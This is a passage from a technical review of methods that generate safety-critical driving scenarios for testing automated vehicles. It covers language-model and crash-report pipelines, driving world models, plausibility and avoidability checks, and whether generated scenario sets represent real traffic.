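| ChatScene | 75.1% |
| ScenGE | 82.0% |

The five older methods have an average collision rate of 50.0%, and ScenGE's rate is 31.96 percentage points higher. But ScenGE's rate is just 6.9 points higher than that of ChatScene, the only one of the five that uses a language model. The word "severe" is also misleading, because the comparison measures how often the agents crashed, not how hard.

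The agents were easy to make crash, since even the weakest method succeeded in 40% of its scenarios. Liu, Guo and colleagues also tested LMDrive, a more capable system that uses cameras, lidar and a language model. Its driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless scenes to 83.7 with the adversary alone and 80.4 when the background traffic was also altered. The last drop is smaller than the reported spread of about five points, so altering the traffic may have had little effect on LMDrive.

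ScenGE's library draws partly on crash records, but these records contribute little to ScenGE's collision rate. Removing the 14 crash types lowered the rate from 82.0% to 80.5%, while removing the driving rules lowered it to 79.4% and removing the licence questions lowered it to 77.4%.

The researchers also staged two of the scenarios 15 times each with a real automated vehicle on a closed road. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle in 11 runs and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in nine. These failures are serious, especially because the researchers had limited the vehicle's speed. However, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is among the first tests an engineer would write by hand, so the result does not show that finding this scenario required a language model.

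### Pipelines that start from crash reports

A crash report gives a language model more information than a one-line prompt, and some reports now concern automated vehicles. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) started with 387 reports that companies had filed with California's DMV. Removing rear-end collisions left 180 reports, and merging similar cases and dropping the simplest left 33. The language model DeepSeek answered questions about each crash and filled in a scenario file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that several simulators can run. Removing rear-end collisions excludes many crashes that the automated car could not have prevented, but also those in which its own unexpected braking played a part.

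Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used the crash reports that NHTSA collects on automated vehicles. Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable description. From these, they kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were driving straight, turning left or turning right, movements their simulator could reproduce easily. They sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups and used GPT-5.2 to generate one scenario per group.

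Safa and colleagues worked with an NHTSA database of crashes that injured people in conventional cars. Their pipeline reads the sketch of the crash as well as the text. The three studies checked their output in different ways:

| Pipeline | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 33 scenarios against the crash reports | All ran and 31 matched, after corrections by hand |
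| Parashar and Fan | 20 scenarios against the recorded road type, movements and presence of a work zone | 17 matched |
| Safa and colleagues | Structured descriptions of 50 crashes against versions written by people | 97–100% accuracy, depending on the type of detail |

The corrections matter because DeepSeek correctly identified the type of 97.6% of the other road users, but the position of only 87.8% and the sequence of actions of 90.2%. If those errors were independent, it would have got all three right for about 77% of road users. In the two scenarios that still did not match after correction, other road users acted at the wrong moment, and a small timing error like this can turn a crash into an uneventful encounter.

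A scenario can also match every sentence of a report and still contain invented details. If a report gives no speed, Txt2Sce starts a car at 6 m/s, while Safa and colleagues use 10 m/s. If a report leaves out the other vehicle's direction, their program has it approach from the opposite direction because they consider that the riskiest arrangement. These defaults make the file runnable, but the developers chose them, so they are not evidence about the crash.

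### When the language model changes the crash

Parashar and Fan use a language model to rewrite crash reports before another step turns them into scenarios. The model replaces crashes that the simulator cannot reproduce and those in which a careless driver hit the automated car from behind. For one group of crashes, the reports contained no useful information about what had happened, so the model made up a complete account of a driver running a red light. In another group, both vehicles had been turning left, but in the rewritten account the automated car drives straight.

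The researchers found errors in three of the 20 final scenarios. In two, the other vehicle moved in the wrong direction, and in the third, the model added a work zone by mistake. The tested software was a simple rule for following the car ahead, and it crashed in four scenarios at the first attempt. All four contained a work zone, including the scenario with the mistaken one.

That mistake did not hinder the search for failures, because the scenario exposed the same weakness as the three correct ones. It would matter if a tester were estimating how often automated cars crash in work zones, where only nine of the 235 recorded crashes occurred. The weakness is unsurprising, since a rule for following other cars is unlikely to account for cones.

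The errors can also affect what counts as a failure. One crash in Safa and colleagues' sample involved a brake failure, and their scenario forced a vehicle into the junction to reproduce it. They treat a match with the original traffic violations as evidence that their scenarios are useful for testing. But when the scenario itself forces the violation, a match shows that the reconstruction is faithful, not that the driving software has a fault.

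### Variety and novelty

Ji and colleagues turned their 33 scenarios into 4,373 by changing the weather, traffic lights, obstacles and the other road users' speed, size and movements. They ran Autoware through 1,832 of them in CARLA and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two thirds were smoothness problems, such as jerky acceleration, and 179 were collisions. About 74% of the collisions happened in rain or fog, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests had such weather.

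Some of the faults were specific to automation. When Autoware started in a lane on the opposite side of the road, two parts of its planner selected different paths, and it got stuck in an endless loop. On a slippery road, it sometimes combined a wide steering angle with so much throttle that the front wheels spun and the car did not move. Crash reports are unlikely to include either fault, because the car never sets off. The researchers found both by altering the reported scenes and running real driving software in them.

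The 4,373 scenarios fall into 1,519 categories, which Ji and colleagues present as evidence of diversity. Two scenarios can belong to different categories because the sun is higher or another car is faster in one of them. The count therefore measures variety and does not show that any scenario is new to test engineers. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe ScenGE's threats as novel, but they measure collisions and driving performance, not how much the threats differ from existing tests.

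Language models learn from public text, which includes crash typologies and descriptions of standard safety tests, so they may well produce familiar scenes. A better measure of novelty would be to run a language-model pipeline and an ordinary search on the same driving software for the same number of hours, then count the faults that only one of them found. Neither the three report-based studies nor the ScenGE study made this comparison, although the ScenGE study did compare collision rates.

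### Generating what the sensors receive

Code written by a language model still needs a simulator to draw the scene. In CARLA, artists and programmers have built the roads, vehicles and weather in advance. A world model replaces much of this work with a neural network trained to predict how a scene will look next. For driving, its task can be written as:

next sensor frame ~ p(frame | earlier frames, action, layout, text)

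The symbol ~ means that the program samples the next frame from a range of likely ones. The action is what the ego vehicle has just done, such as braking or steering left. The layout specifies roads, traffic lights and other road users, and the text might describe fog or a flooded street.

During a test, the driving software processes a generated frame and chooses an action, which the world model uses to generate the next frame. This cycle repeats many times. Because each new frame depends on the software's action, the simulation can be closed-loop rather than a fixed video, provided that other road users also respond realistically.

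Waymo announced such a system, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. Engineers built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. They then trained it further to generate lidar data in the format of Waymo's own sensors. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

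An engineer can change the action input to see what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of giving way. Changing the layout input can add another vehicle or alter a traffic light. A text prompt can change the time of day or create an entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road.

### Apollo World and the kilometres it could replace

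Baidu launched a similar system, Apollo World, on November 3, 2026. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) reports that the system's simulated drivers and pedestrians react to the ego vehicle and that it can test complete trips. Baidu trained it on more than a billion selected frames. Liang Wang, a chief architect at the company, said the role of a world model is to test the safety of autonomous driving rather than to generate videos.

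According to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), Baidu says Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. Baidu normally needs more than 700,000 km of road tests for each new software version, a distance Apollo World could simulate in a week.

Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that the road tests covered 700,000 km with a safety operator and no dangerous situations. Under the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, such a record shows with 95% confidence that dangerous situations occur less than once in about 233,000 km. The same distance in Apollo World would support that conclusion only if dangerous situations arose there as often as on the road and the software responded to them in the same way.

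Baidu uses Apollo World to both train and test its driving software. This could make the test too easy, because software can learn the peculiarities of a simulator. For example, if generated pedestrians always slow slightly before stepping off the kerb, the software may rely on a warning that real pedestrians do not give. Testing in a separate simulator or on a track would help reveal this problem.

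The Waymo and Baidu announcements demonstrate what the systems can generate, but they contain no measurements of how often generated objects are wrong, how closely the simulated lidar matches real lidar, or how well failures in simulation predict failures on the road.

### What researchers have measured

Early studies judged generated driving video mainly by its statistical resemblance to real footage, according to *VehDyn* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for how vehicles move in such videos. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a scene can serve as a test, because a video may have convincing light and texture even if a car accelerates faster than its tyres would allow.

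*WorldLens* (Cottereau, Gao and colleagues, 2025) evaluated driving world models on five aspects, including how well they follow actions and how useful their output is for other driving tasks. No model was best at everything. Those with convincing textures often violated physics, while those with stable geometry were worse at reproducing behaviour.

A test also requires the generated scene to follow the ego vehicle's actions. *BirdDreams* (2026) describes a model that generates the view from the car together with a simplified view from above, which helps it keep track of where each vehicle is. In tests on nuScenes and another driving dataset, the ego vehicle's path in the generated video was closer to the intended path than in video from earlier models.

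A world model must move other vehicles correctly as well as the ego vehicle, as the title of *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene* (2026) suggests. For example, if the ego vehicle cuts in, the car behind should slow down. BirdDreams produced this reaction in selected examples, and people preferred its traffic to that of a simpler model, but neither result shows how often other drivers react correctly.

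Such reactions are hard to measure because a recording shows only what happened after the action the driver took, not what the car behind would have done if that driver had braked. Even the recorded action might have led to several different outcomes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, therefore argues that a model should assign probability to the feasible outcomes and should not be penalized for failing to reproduce the recorded one. It also calls for separate results on rare events, since average city driving is a weak test. For instance, a low error on nuScenes is little evidence that a model can simulate a flood well.

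### Errors in generated sensor data

A world model may wrongly add or remove objects. If a car appears out of nowhere, the ego vehicle may brake hard, and the tester may record a fault that no real situation would have caused. Removing an object can hide a real fault. For example, testers could not use a world model that removes pedestrians once they are hidden from view to test for the tracking failure in the Cruise crash, because the pedestrian would no longer be in the scene.

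Objects can also differ between camera views. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) attributes these inconsistencies and invented details to generating each camera's view separately. Xiaomi's model instead builds a shared three-dimensional record of the scene that changes over time and uses it for every view. The company reports stable scenes without invented objects, but supports this with example images rather than an error rate.

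Small errors in geometry can accumulate because each generated frame becomes an input for the next. Suppose a model widens the road by 0.1% per frame and produces ten frames a second. After 20 seconds, a 3.5 m lane would be nearly 4.3 m wide, and a manoeuvre that should be too tight would be easy. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations and has built a more efficient version of its model for them. Some failures, such as Waymo's school-bus fault, may appear only in long runs.

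When driving software combines camera and lidar data, the generated data for the two sensors must match. If the image contains a pedestrian but the lidar data show empty road, the software faces a conflict that the tester did not intend. To address this, *UniDriveDreamer* (2026) uses a single diffusion model to generate both kinds of data together. It stores each lidar sweep as an image in which every pixel gives a distance, and it compresses the camera and lidar images with separate networks before the diffusion step.

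*Sensor2Sensor* (2026) also generates both kinds of data together, and measures the lidar's accuracy with the Chamfer distance. In its simplest form, this is the average distance from each point in one set to the nearest point in the other, taken in both directions. The paper reports more accurate lidar than earlier methods produced, and human judges also preferred its lidar.

However, an average over all points can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose a real lidar sweep contains 100,000 points, 100 of which come from a pedestrian. If the generated sweep leaves out the pedestrian and the nearest generated points are on average 1 m away, the average distance from real to generated points rises by only 1 mm. Shifting every point by 1 cm could add up to 10 mm, although it would hardly affect the driving. For safety tests, developers therefore also need to check whether each important object appears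 in the data from both sensors.

Generated sensor data cannot be compared with real data when none exist. Waymo wants to simulate situations that its fleet has never encountered, so its model has to infer the lidar data from what it learned from ordinary scenes and videos. If the model generates an elephant, for example, engineers can judge whether it looks right on camera, but they cannot check its lidar points unless somebody has scanned a real elephant with a comparable sensor.

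### Unknown probabilities

A world model also does not provide the probabilities needed to turn test failures into a crash rate. When an engineer requests a scene with a tornado, the model estimates how the scene might look and develop, but not how often a car would encounter one. The engineer would need to get that frequency from another source.

Events in generated scenes may also occur at the wrong rate. If a pedestrian steps into the road in one in ten simulated runs, that share depends partly on the training videos and on how the engineer worded the prompt. People are more likely to film and share unusual events than an ordinary drive to work. Further training on recorded driving may reduce this bias, but Waymo and Baidu have not published evidence that the rates of dangerous behaviour in their generated scenes match those on real roads.

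### The flooded street

One of Waymo's demonstrations in February 2026 showed a suburban cul-de-sac with standing flood water and floating furniture. The real flood that led to Waymo's recall came on April 20. According to NHTSA, Waymo's safety board decided on the recall four days later, and the company filed its report on May 6.

The sequence shows that the ability to generate a dangerous situation does not ensure that a car behaves correctly in it. A simulated flood tests the driving software only if that software controls the car and the engineers have decided that merely slowing down is a failure. Even then, simulating a flood in a cul-de-sac might not reveal this fault, which affected driving on faster roads.

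More realistic sensor data might not have helped, because the real car detected the water. Engineers could have tested its response in a much simpler simulator by sending the planner a report of deep water and varying the speed limit. A world model is more useful when perception is the uncertain step, for example when a car has to recognise a closed lane from widely spaced cones.

The sequence does not show that Waymo's simulation failed to find the fault. The company has not disclosed which flood tests it ran before April or what happened in them. Several explanations fit the public facts:

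| What may have happened before April 20 | Where the weakness would lie |
|---|---|
| Waymo had not tested floods on fast roads | The choice of scenarios |
| The software stopped in simulation but not on the road | The simulator |
| The test accepted slowing down as a safe response | The pass criterion |
| A test revealed the fault, but the cars stayed in service | The decision to deploy |

The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the fault may also be older than the world model. Waymo does not say in its caption for the flooded cul-de-sac whether its driving software was in control.

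## Whether a single generated scenario could happen

When an automated vehicle crashes in a generated scenario, its developers have to decide whether the same thing could happen on a real road. A scenario is plausible, even if extremely rare, when everyone in it moves in a way that is physically possible and that a real road user might choose. Researchers check plausibility with traffic models, human raters and limits on movement. Whether the automated vehicle could have avoided the crash is a separate question, because plausible crashes can be unavoidable.

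### Physical and geometric checks

The weakest check is whether the vehicles could move as described. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit each vehicle's speed, acceleration, turning rate and sideways acceleration. They also limit pedestrians to 3.5 m/s and cyclists to 12 m/s.

A speed and a steering angle may be reasonable separately but impossible together, because sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve. On a curve with a 25 m radius, a car at 10 m/s needs 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which tyres can produce on a dry road. At 20 m/s it needs 16 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can produce.

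A slightly stronger check rejects scenarios in which vehicles leave the road or overlap before the crash. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a measure that counts collisions between any two simulated road users other than the ego vehicle. This measure would detect an adversary that drives through a parked van to reach its target.

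Recordings of real driving can also fail these checks. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Of the recorded paths, 4.2% included a collision and 16.3% left the road, which Cornelisse attributes to labelling errors. A tester who rejects every slight overlap would therefore discard some real traffic.

Road users in a scenario also must not react to something before they could know about it. Zeng and colleagues ran CTG++, a diffusion model that generates all the vehicles' movements together, and in all 500 outputs the ego vehicle responded before it could have observed the attack. Reacting this early makes the danger look easier to avoid than it is.

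### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores traffic models

Deliberate ramming can pass all of these checks. Testers can reject a ramming scenario if a traffic model gives its movements a low probability, but this works only if the model resembles real traffic. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a widely used benchmark for measuring how closely a model does so.

Under the current rules, set out in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a traffic model receives a map and one second of recorded movement for every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. It must generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds in which road users react to one another. The part of the model that drives the automated car must be separate from the part that moves everyone else, so that developers could in principle test new driving software in the same traffic.

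The recording contains only one continuation, although many others were possible. The score therefore depends on how likely the recorded continuation is, judging by the 32 generated ones. It uses ten features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning rate, change in turning rate |
| Interaction | Collision, distance to the nearest road user, time to collision |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road's edge, running a red light |

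Suppose the recorded car slowed to 6 m/s before a crossing. If eight of the 32 versions have a speed close to that, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 0.25. If only one does, the likelihood is about 0.03. The final score is a weighted average over all features, and higher is better. According to Cornelisse, the code pools all the moments of a run, so a car that brakes at the wrong time can score as well as one that brakes at the right time.

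According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open. The leaderboards use the 2025 version of the score, which now takes red lights into account. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists scores of 0.3985 for a model in which every road user keeps a constant velocity, 0.7200 for the diffusion model VBD and 0.7855 for SMART-R1. The paper that introduced SMART-R1, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), gives 0.7852 for another model, TrajTok. On the slightly different 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules.

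These numbers are hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest possible score. On a set of scenarios without labelling errors, Cornelisse scored 0.82 by submitting 32 copies of the recording itself and 0.454 by submitting random driving. A higher score does not guarantee fewer crashes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on human driving scored 0.755, while agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but crashed less often.

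### Why a realistic crash gets a low score

Cornelisse calculates that collisions and leaving the road each account for a quarter of the score. Adding one collision to each of the 32 perfect copies cut their score by the full quarter, from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single copy had almost no effect, because the score depends only on whether each copy contains a collision.

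Avoiding collisions can also lower the score. Cornelisse took recorded paths that included labelling errors and removed every collision and departure from the road. The edited paths scored 0.72, near the bottom of the leaderboard, because they no longer reproduced the errors.

A generator that makes the adversary crash in all 32 versions would score close to zero on the collision feature, however realistic the crash, because the recorded drive ended safely. Hard braking before impact would also lower its scores on the motion features. These low scores would only tell the tester that the crash differs from an uneventful drive, which is already known. Waymo designed the challenge for models of everyday traffic, so its scores are of limited use for judging generated crashes.

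For the same reason, the less realistic of two crashes can score better when both are compared with ordinary driving. In the real crashes analysed in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, drivers tended to brake harder as the impact approached. A car that holds a steady speed until it hits the ego vehicle is less realistic, but its acceleration is closer to that of ordinary driving.

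### What people consider realistic

People may notice strange behaviour that none of these features measures. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) asked 30 experienced drivers to watch 12 randomly chosen videos of safety violations from its generator, PToP. They rated the realism of the surrounding vehicles' movements from 1 (very unrealistic) to 5 (very realistic). Every video had a median rating above 3, and only one video had a mean below 3. Agreement between raters was substantial, with a weighted kappa of 0.714, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

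The drivers saw no real crashes for comparison, so it is unclear how high a real one would have scored. Cars do sometimes move into the same space from opposite sides, but one of the drivers objected to a video in which two cars changed lanes at the same time and collided, saying "I don't think this would happen in the real world".

In other studies, people compared videos. For *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), 40 students from the developers' laboratory, none of whom worked on the project, ranked videos from three generators across five types of crash. They preferred Ctrl-Crash for both physical realism and visual quality, and the differences were statistically significant. But a ranking only compares the videos with each other, so even the top-ranked video may not have been realistic.

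*SafeMVDrive* (2025) collected 660 answers from 22 people who compared pairs of videos. The questionnaire's instruction was to choose the more realistic video, but the paper describes the task as choosing the one with higher visual quality. These criteria differ, since a sharp video may show an unrealistic manoeuvre.

Realism ratings also depend on the viewer's age and viewpoint. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024) found that participants aged 18 to 30 rated simulated tests as 17% more realistic than older participants did, and that tests seemed more realistic when people watched from the driver's seat. Human judgement covers more aspects of a scenario than the other checks, but it is not necessarily more reliable.

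### Whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash

An unavoidable crash can be realistic, as when an SUV hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. Testers look for avoidable crashes because those are more likely to reveal something developers can fix. The systematic review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) found that most studies had not considered whether the failure was avoidable.

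Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead of a car. The car starts braking after 0.2 seconds and slows at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

distance = speed × 0.2 + speed² / (2 × 8)

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 m | 6.25 m | 8.25 m | Hits the pedestrian at 2 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 1.8 m | 5.06 m | 6.86 m | Stops with about 1.1 m to spare |

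At 10 m/s, braking cannot prevent the crash once the pedestrian appears. But the car could have stopped from any speed below about 9.8 m/s, so it may have been going too fast past a van that could hide someone. A tester would miss this fault by discarding every crash that is unavoidable after the danger appears. The tester also has to judge how the car approached the van, based on what the car could see at the time.

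Definitions of avoidability differ on when to start judging the ego vehicle. Zeng and colleagues require the vehicle to keep its original movement until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. A scenario is avoidable if, from then on, the vehicle has a physically possible path that stays on the road and avoids any collision except one from behind. By this definition, the crash at 10 m/s is unavoidable unless the car can steer around the pedestrian.

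In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) look instead at the two seconds before impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in those two seconds, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 m to spare. The rule includes no reaction time. In the pedestrian example, the impact comes 1.2 seconds after the pedestrian appears, so the road looked clear for the first 0.8 seconds of that period. Applied literally, the rule would count this crash as avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues describe the rule as a rough proxy with thresholds they chose themselves.

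Like STRIVE's solution check, Zeng and colleagues' search for a safe path uses the other vehicles' future movements. They therefore added a second test that doesn't use this information, in which the ego vehicle only brakes in its lane after the reaction delay. Braking at no more than 2 m/s² avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios that had passed their other checks, so the scenarios were fair but also rather easy.

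### Why a high collision rate is not enough

A program can make almost any software crash by placing another car directly in front of it. Ghazal and colleagues compared three generators in CARLA, using the simulator's built-in driver. ChatScene turns descriptions into scenarios with a language model, and PAFOT uses an evolutionary search over positions around the ego vehicle. Teach-to-Crash, the researchers' own method, uses one language model to write scenarios and a second to advise it when progress stalls. These are the results with the ego vehicle travelling at about 48 mph:

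| Generator | Scenarios with a collision | Collisions judged avoidable | Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 75.7% | 78.7% | 59.5 |
| PAFOT | 80.5% | 30.8% | 24.7 |
| Teach-to-Crash | 90.5% | 80.3% | 72.5 |

PAFOT caused more collisions than ChatScene but fewer than half as many avoidable ones. Ghazal and colleagues suspect that PAFOT sometimes places a car right beside the ego vehicle, causing an almost immediate crash. Teach-to-Crash has an advantage in this comparison because its instructions are to cause avoidable collisions.

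The share of avoidable collisions also depends on the vehicle under test. At 60 mph, ChatScene's share was only 23.6%. Under the researchers' rule, a car needs about 57 m of clear road to stop from 60 mph and 37 m from 48 mph, which may explain part of the change. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), 141 of 3,730 simulation runs contained unavoidable collisions. These figures are comparable only if the studies use the same speeds and definition of an avoidable collision.

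Methods that produce more collisions often produce less realistic scenarios. *CounterScene* (2026) measured vehicles' average deviation from their recorded paths eight to ten seconds into a scene. CTG, a diffusion model that keeps traffic close to normal, had a collision rate of 2.0%. STRIVE reached 15.3%, but with an average deviation of more than 2.7 m. CounterScene reached 22.7% with a deviation of about 1.9 m, which its developers present as avoiding the trade-off.

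CounterScene changes only one vehicle's behaviour, so a low average distance from the recording may partly reflect all the vehicles it leaves unchanged. This distance is also a poor measure of realism for a crash, because a vehicle usually has to leave its recorded path to cause one. *Adv-BMT* (2025) instead compared the distributions of speed and acceleration with those in real traffic. Its generator produced more collisions than earlier methods, but slightly less realistic speeds and accelerations.

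Implausible starting positions can also cause unrealistic movement. According to *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), a model trained on ordinary driving may send vehicles off the road if the generator starts them in such positions.

Zeng and colleagues measured how making a scenario harder affects its validity. In 100 scenes, their program made the car in front brake so that the ego vehicle would hit it if it did not react. They then also required the car in front to stop completely and set a minimum for how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake to stop behind it. A valid scenario had to be dangerous, avoidable and free of other collisions:

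| Minimum braking requested | Valid scenarios out of 100 | Median braking needed to avoid the crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 m/s² | 72 | 1.5 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 68 | 1.75 m/s² |
| 4 m/s² | 64 | 2.0 m/s² |

The values in the last column are lower than the requested values because they measure the braking needed to avoid contact within the five-second scene, not to stop completely. As the requested braking increased, fewer scenarios were both hard enough and avoidable.

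### Unfamiliar events

Checks based on likelihood or experience tend to reject unfamiliar events, which scenario generation is partly meant to find. A traffic model trained on ordinary driving would probably give a very low probability to the pickup towed backwards in Phoenix, so a filter based on that model could discard that scenario. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, as Cruise's staff did when they dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a crash.

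One option is to discard only impossible scenarios and examine the rest in order of likelihood. Adaptive stress testing does something similar by searching for the most likely failure. Ranking scenarios this way keeps the strange ones available, but developers with thousands of failures to examine may never reach the least likely ones.

Comparing scenarios with crash records, as CrashSim's developers do, lets a filter accept more emergency behaviour, but the filter still favours crashes that human drivers have already had. Stoler and colleagues narrowed their crash data further by leaving out videos of unavoidable collisions.

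Testers can also judge the parts of a scenario separately. Suppose a scenario contains three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The probability of all three is one in a million, so a filter that rejects anything rarer than 1 in 100,000 would discard the scenario, even though none of its parts is strange. In one such scenario from PToP, a car behind a cyclist speeds up, the cyclist moves into the next lane to let it pass, and the automated car in that lane hits the cyclist. Judging each reaction in its context would keep this scenario, but might still reject the one with the pickup, because the pickup's own movement is the unusual part.

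An implausible scenario can still lead to a useful one. If software fails when an adversary swerves impossibly hard, engineers can make the swerve gentler and run the test again. If the software still fails in a believable version, it no longer matters that the original was implausible. Zeng and colleagues' program looks for the smallest change to an ordinary scene that produces a specified danger, which limits unnecessary strangeness from the start. But someone has to specify the danger first, so the program does not address dangers nobody has thought of.

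For the strangest scenarios, reviewers can ask what could cause the event instead of whether they have seen it before. For example, a pickup moving backwards across a lane looks like a simulator error if the reviewer doesn't notice the tow truck pulling it.

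## Whether a set of generated scenarios represents real traffic

A set of generated scenarios is representative if it has the same mix of situations and severities as real traffic. Engineers can find a fault without a representative set, but they need one to estimate how many crashes or injuries a system would prevent. Otherwise, the estimate can be wrong even if each scenario is plausible.

The mix can even determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose brake A prevents 95% of minor crashes and 40% of severe ones, while brake B prevents 80% and 70%. These are the shares of all crashes they would prevent:

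| Minor crashes in the set | Brake A | Brake B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 78% |
| 20% | 51% | 72% |

If four in five real crashes are minor, brake A prevents more crashes. An engineer whose test set contains mostly severe crashes would wrongly conclude that brake A prevents fewer, even if each scenario were an exact copy of a real crash.

Wu (2024), in *Generation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, points out that simulations of everyday traffic tend to produce too many mild crashes, while generators that draw on crash databases tend to produce too many severe ones. Researchers often check generated scenarios only by comparing charts, and they rarely check severity.

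### Crashes at a simulated roundabout

One early exception was NeuralNDE, a learned traffic simulator from the University of Michigan. Yan, Zou and colleagues built it for a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in the state (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023). Roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second, and a neural network learned to predict how all the vehicles would move next.

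The network reproduced ordinary driving well but could crash far too often, because its training data contained few dangerous moments. The researchers therefore added a second network that changes the vehicles' movements when a crash is about to happen. To keep some crashes in the simulation, they let a small share of the predicted ones go ahead. They set this share separately for each type of crash:

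share allowed = overall share × (type's share of real crashes / type's share of simulated crashes)

Suppose the simulator has to allow 2% of predicted crashes to match the real crash rate. If rear-end collisions make up 70% of simulated crashes but only 50% of real ones, it can match the real proportions by allowing 1.4% of predicted rear-end collisions and 3.3% of other predicted crashes.

In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The types and severities of its crashes were also close to those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. But the researchers had tuned the simulator to match crash rate and type, so the agreement on those mainly shows that the tuning worked. Severity is a better test because they did not tune for it directly, although it partly depends on crash type. Some of the same researchers later tuned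 TeraSim to match crash rate and type as well.

The simulator counts any overlap between two vehicles as a crash, but police reports leave out many light contacts. Matching the simulator to the number of reported crashes could therefore make its contact rate too low.

Traffic at the roundabout is also a poor guide to driving elsewhere. The real crash rate there is equivalent to about 195 crashes per million miles, roughly a hundred times the national average. Yan and colleagues proposed covering larger areas by using NeuralNDE at junctions and simple driving rules on the roads between them. They demonstrated this on a small network, but the reference data came from SUMO, a rule-based simulator, so it remains unproven that the method would match traffic on a real network.

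### Building 5,000 rear-end crashes

Wu and colleagues at Chalmers and Volvo Cars started from crash data instead of simulating traffic until crashes occurred. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, set out to represent American rear-end crashes from light contact to severe impact. They described the five seconds before each crash with twelve parameters:

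| What the parameters describe | Number |
|---|---|
| The lead vehicle's speed, drawn as up to three straight lines | 6 |
| The following vehicle's initial speed and its distance from the lead vehicle | 2 |
| The following driver's behaviour | 4 |

The model of the lead vehicle's speed came from the group's earlier paper, *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023). The group found that lead vehicles behaved in more varied ways than most studies had assumed, which was that they brake or accelerate at a constant rate. Some braked hard and then gently, for example, and others stood still for the whole five seconds.

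The four behaviour parameters are the driver's hardest braking, the preferred time gap to the vehicle ahead, how long the driver looks away after the situation becomes urgent, and when the driver starts to ignore the vehicle ahead. The last parameter covers the roughly 9% of crashes in which both vehicles are standing still and the following driver then pulls away and hits the lead vehicle.

No single source contained all twelve parameters or the right mix of severities, so the researchers combined SHRP2, CISS and GIDAS and gave some crashes more weight than others.

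The usual way to weight crashes so that they match a target distribution is to group them by severity, then divide each group's target total by the number of crashes in it. This fails if a group is empty, because it requires dividing by zero. Wu and colleagues instead drew values from the target distribution and split each value's weight among the real crashes closest to it. Crashes that were never among the closest got a weight of zero. Of the 524 crashes with data on the following vehicle, 324 got a weight above zero.

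The weighting also reduced the influence of assumptions made in reconstructing crashes. In 15% of the crashes with data on both vehicles, the data put the following vehicle at exactly 50 km/h five seconds before impact, probably because investigators had assumed it was driving at the speed limit. The correlation between the two vehicles' initial speeds rose from 0.53 in the raw data to 0.78 after weighting.

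However, the target severity distribution came from only 132 crashes, 83 from SHRP2 and 49 from CISS. If that sample has the wrong mix of severities, the weighted scenarios and any results based on them will carry the same error.

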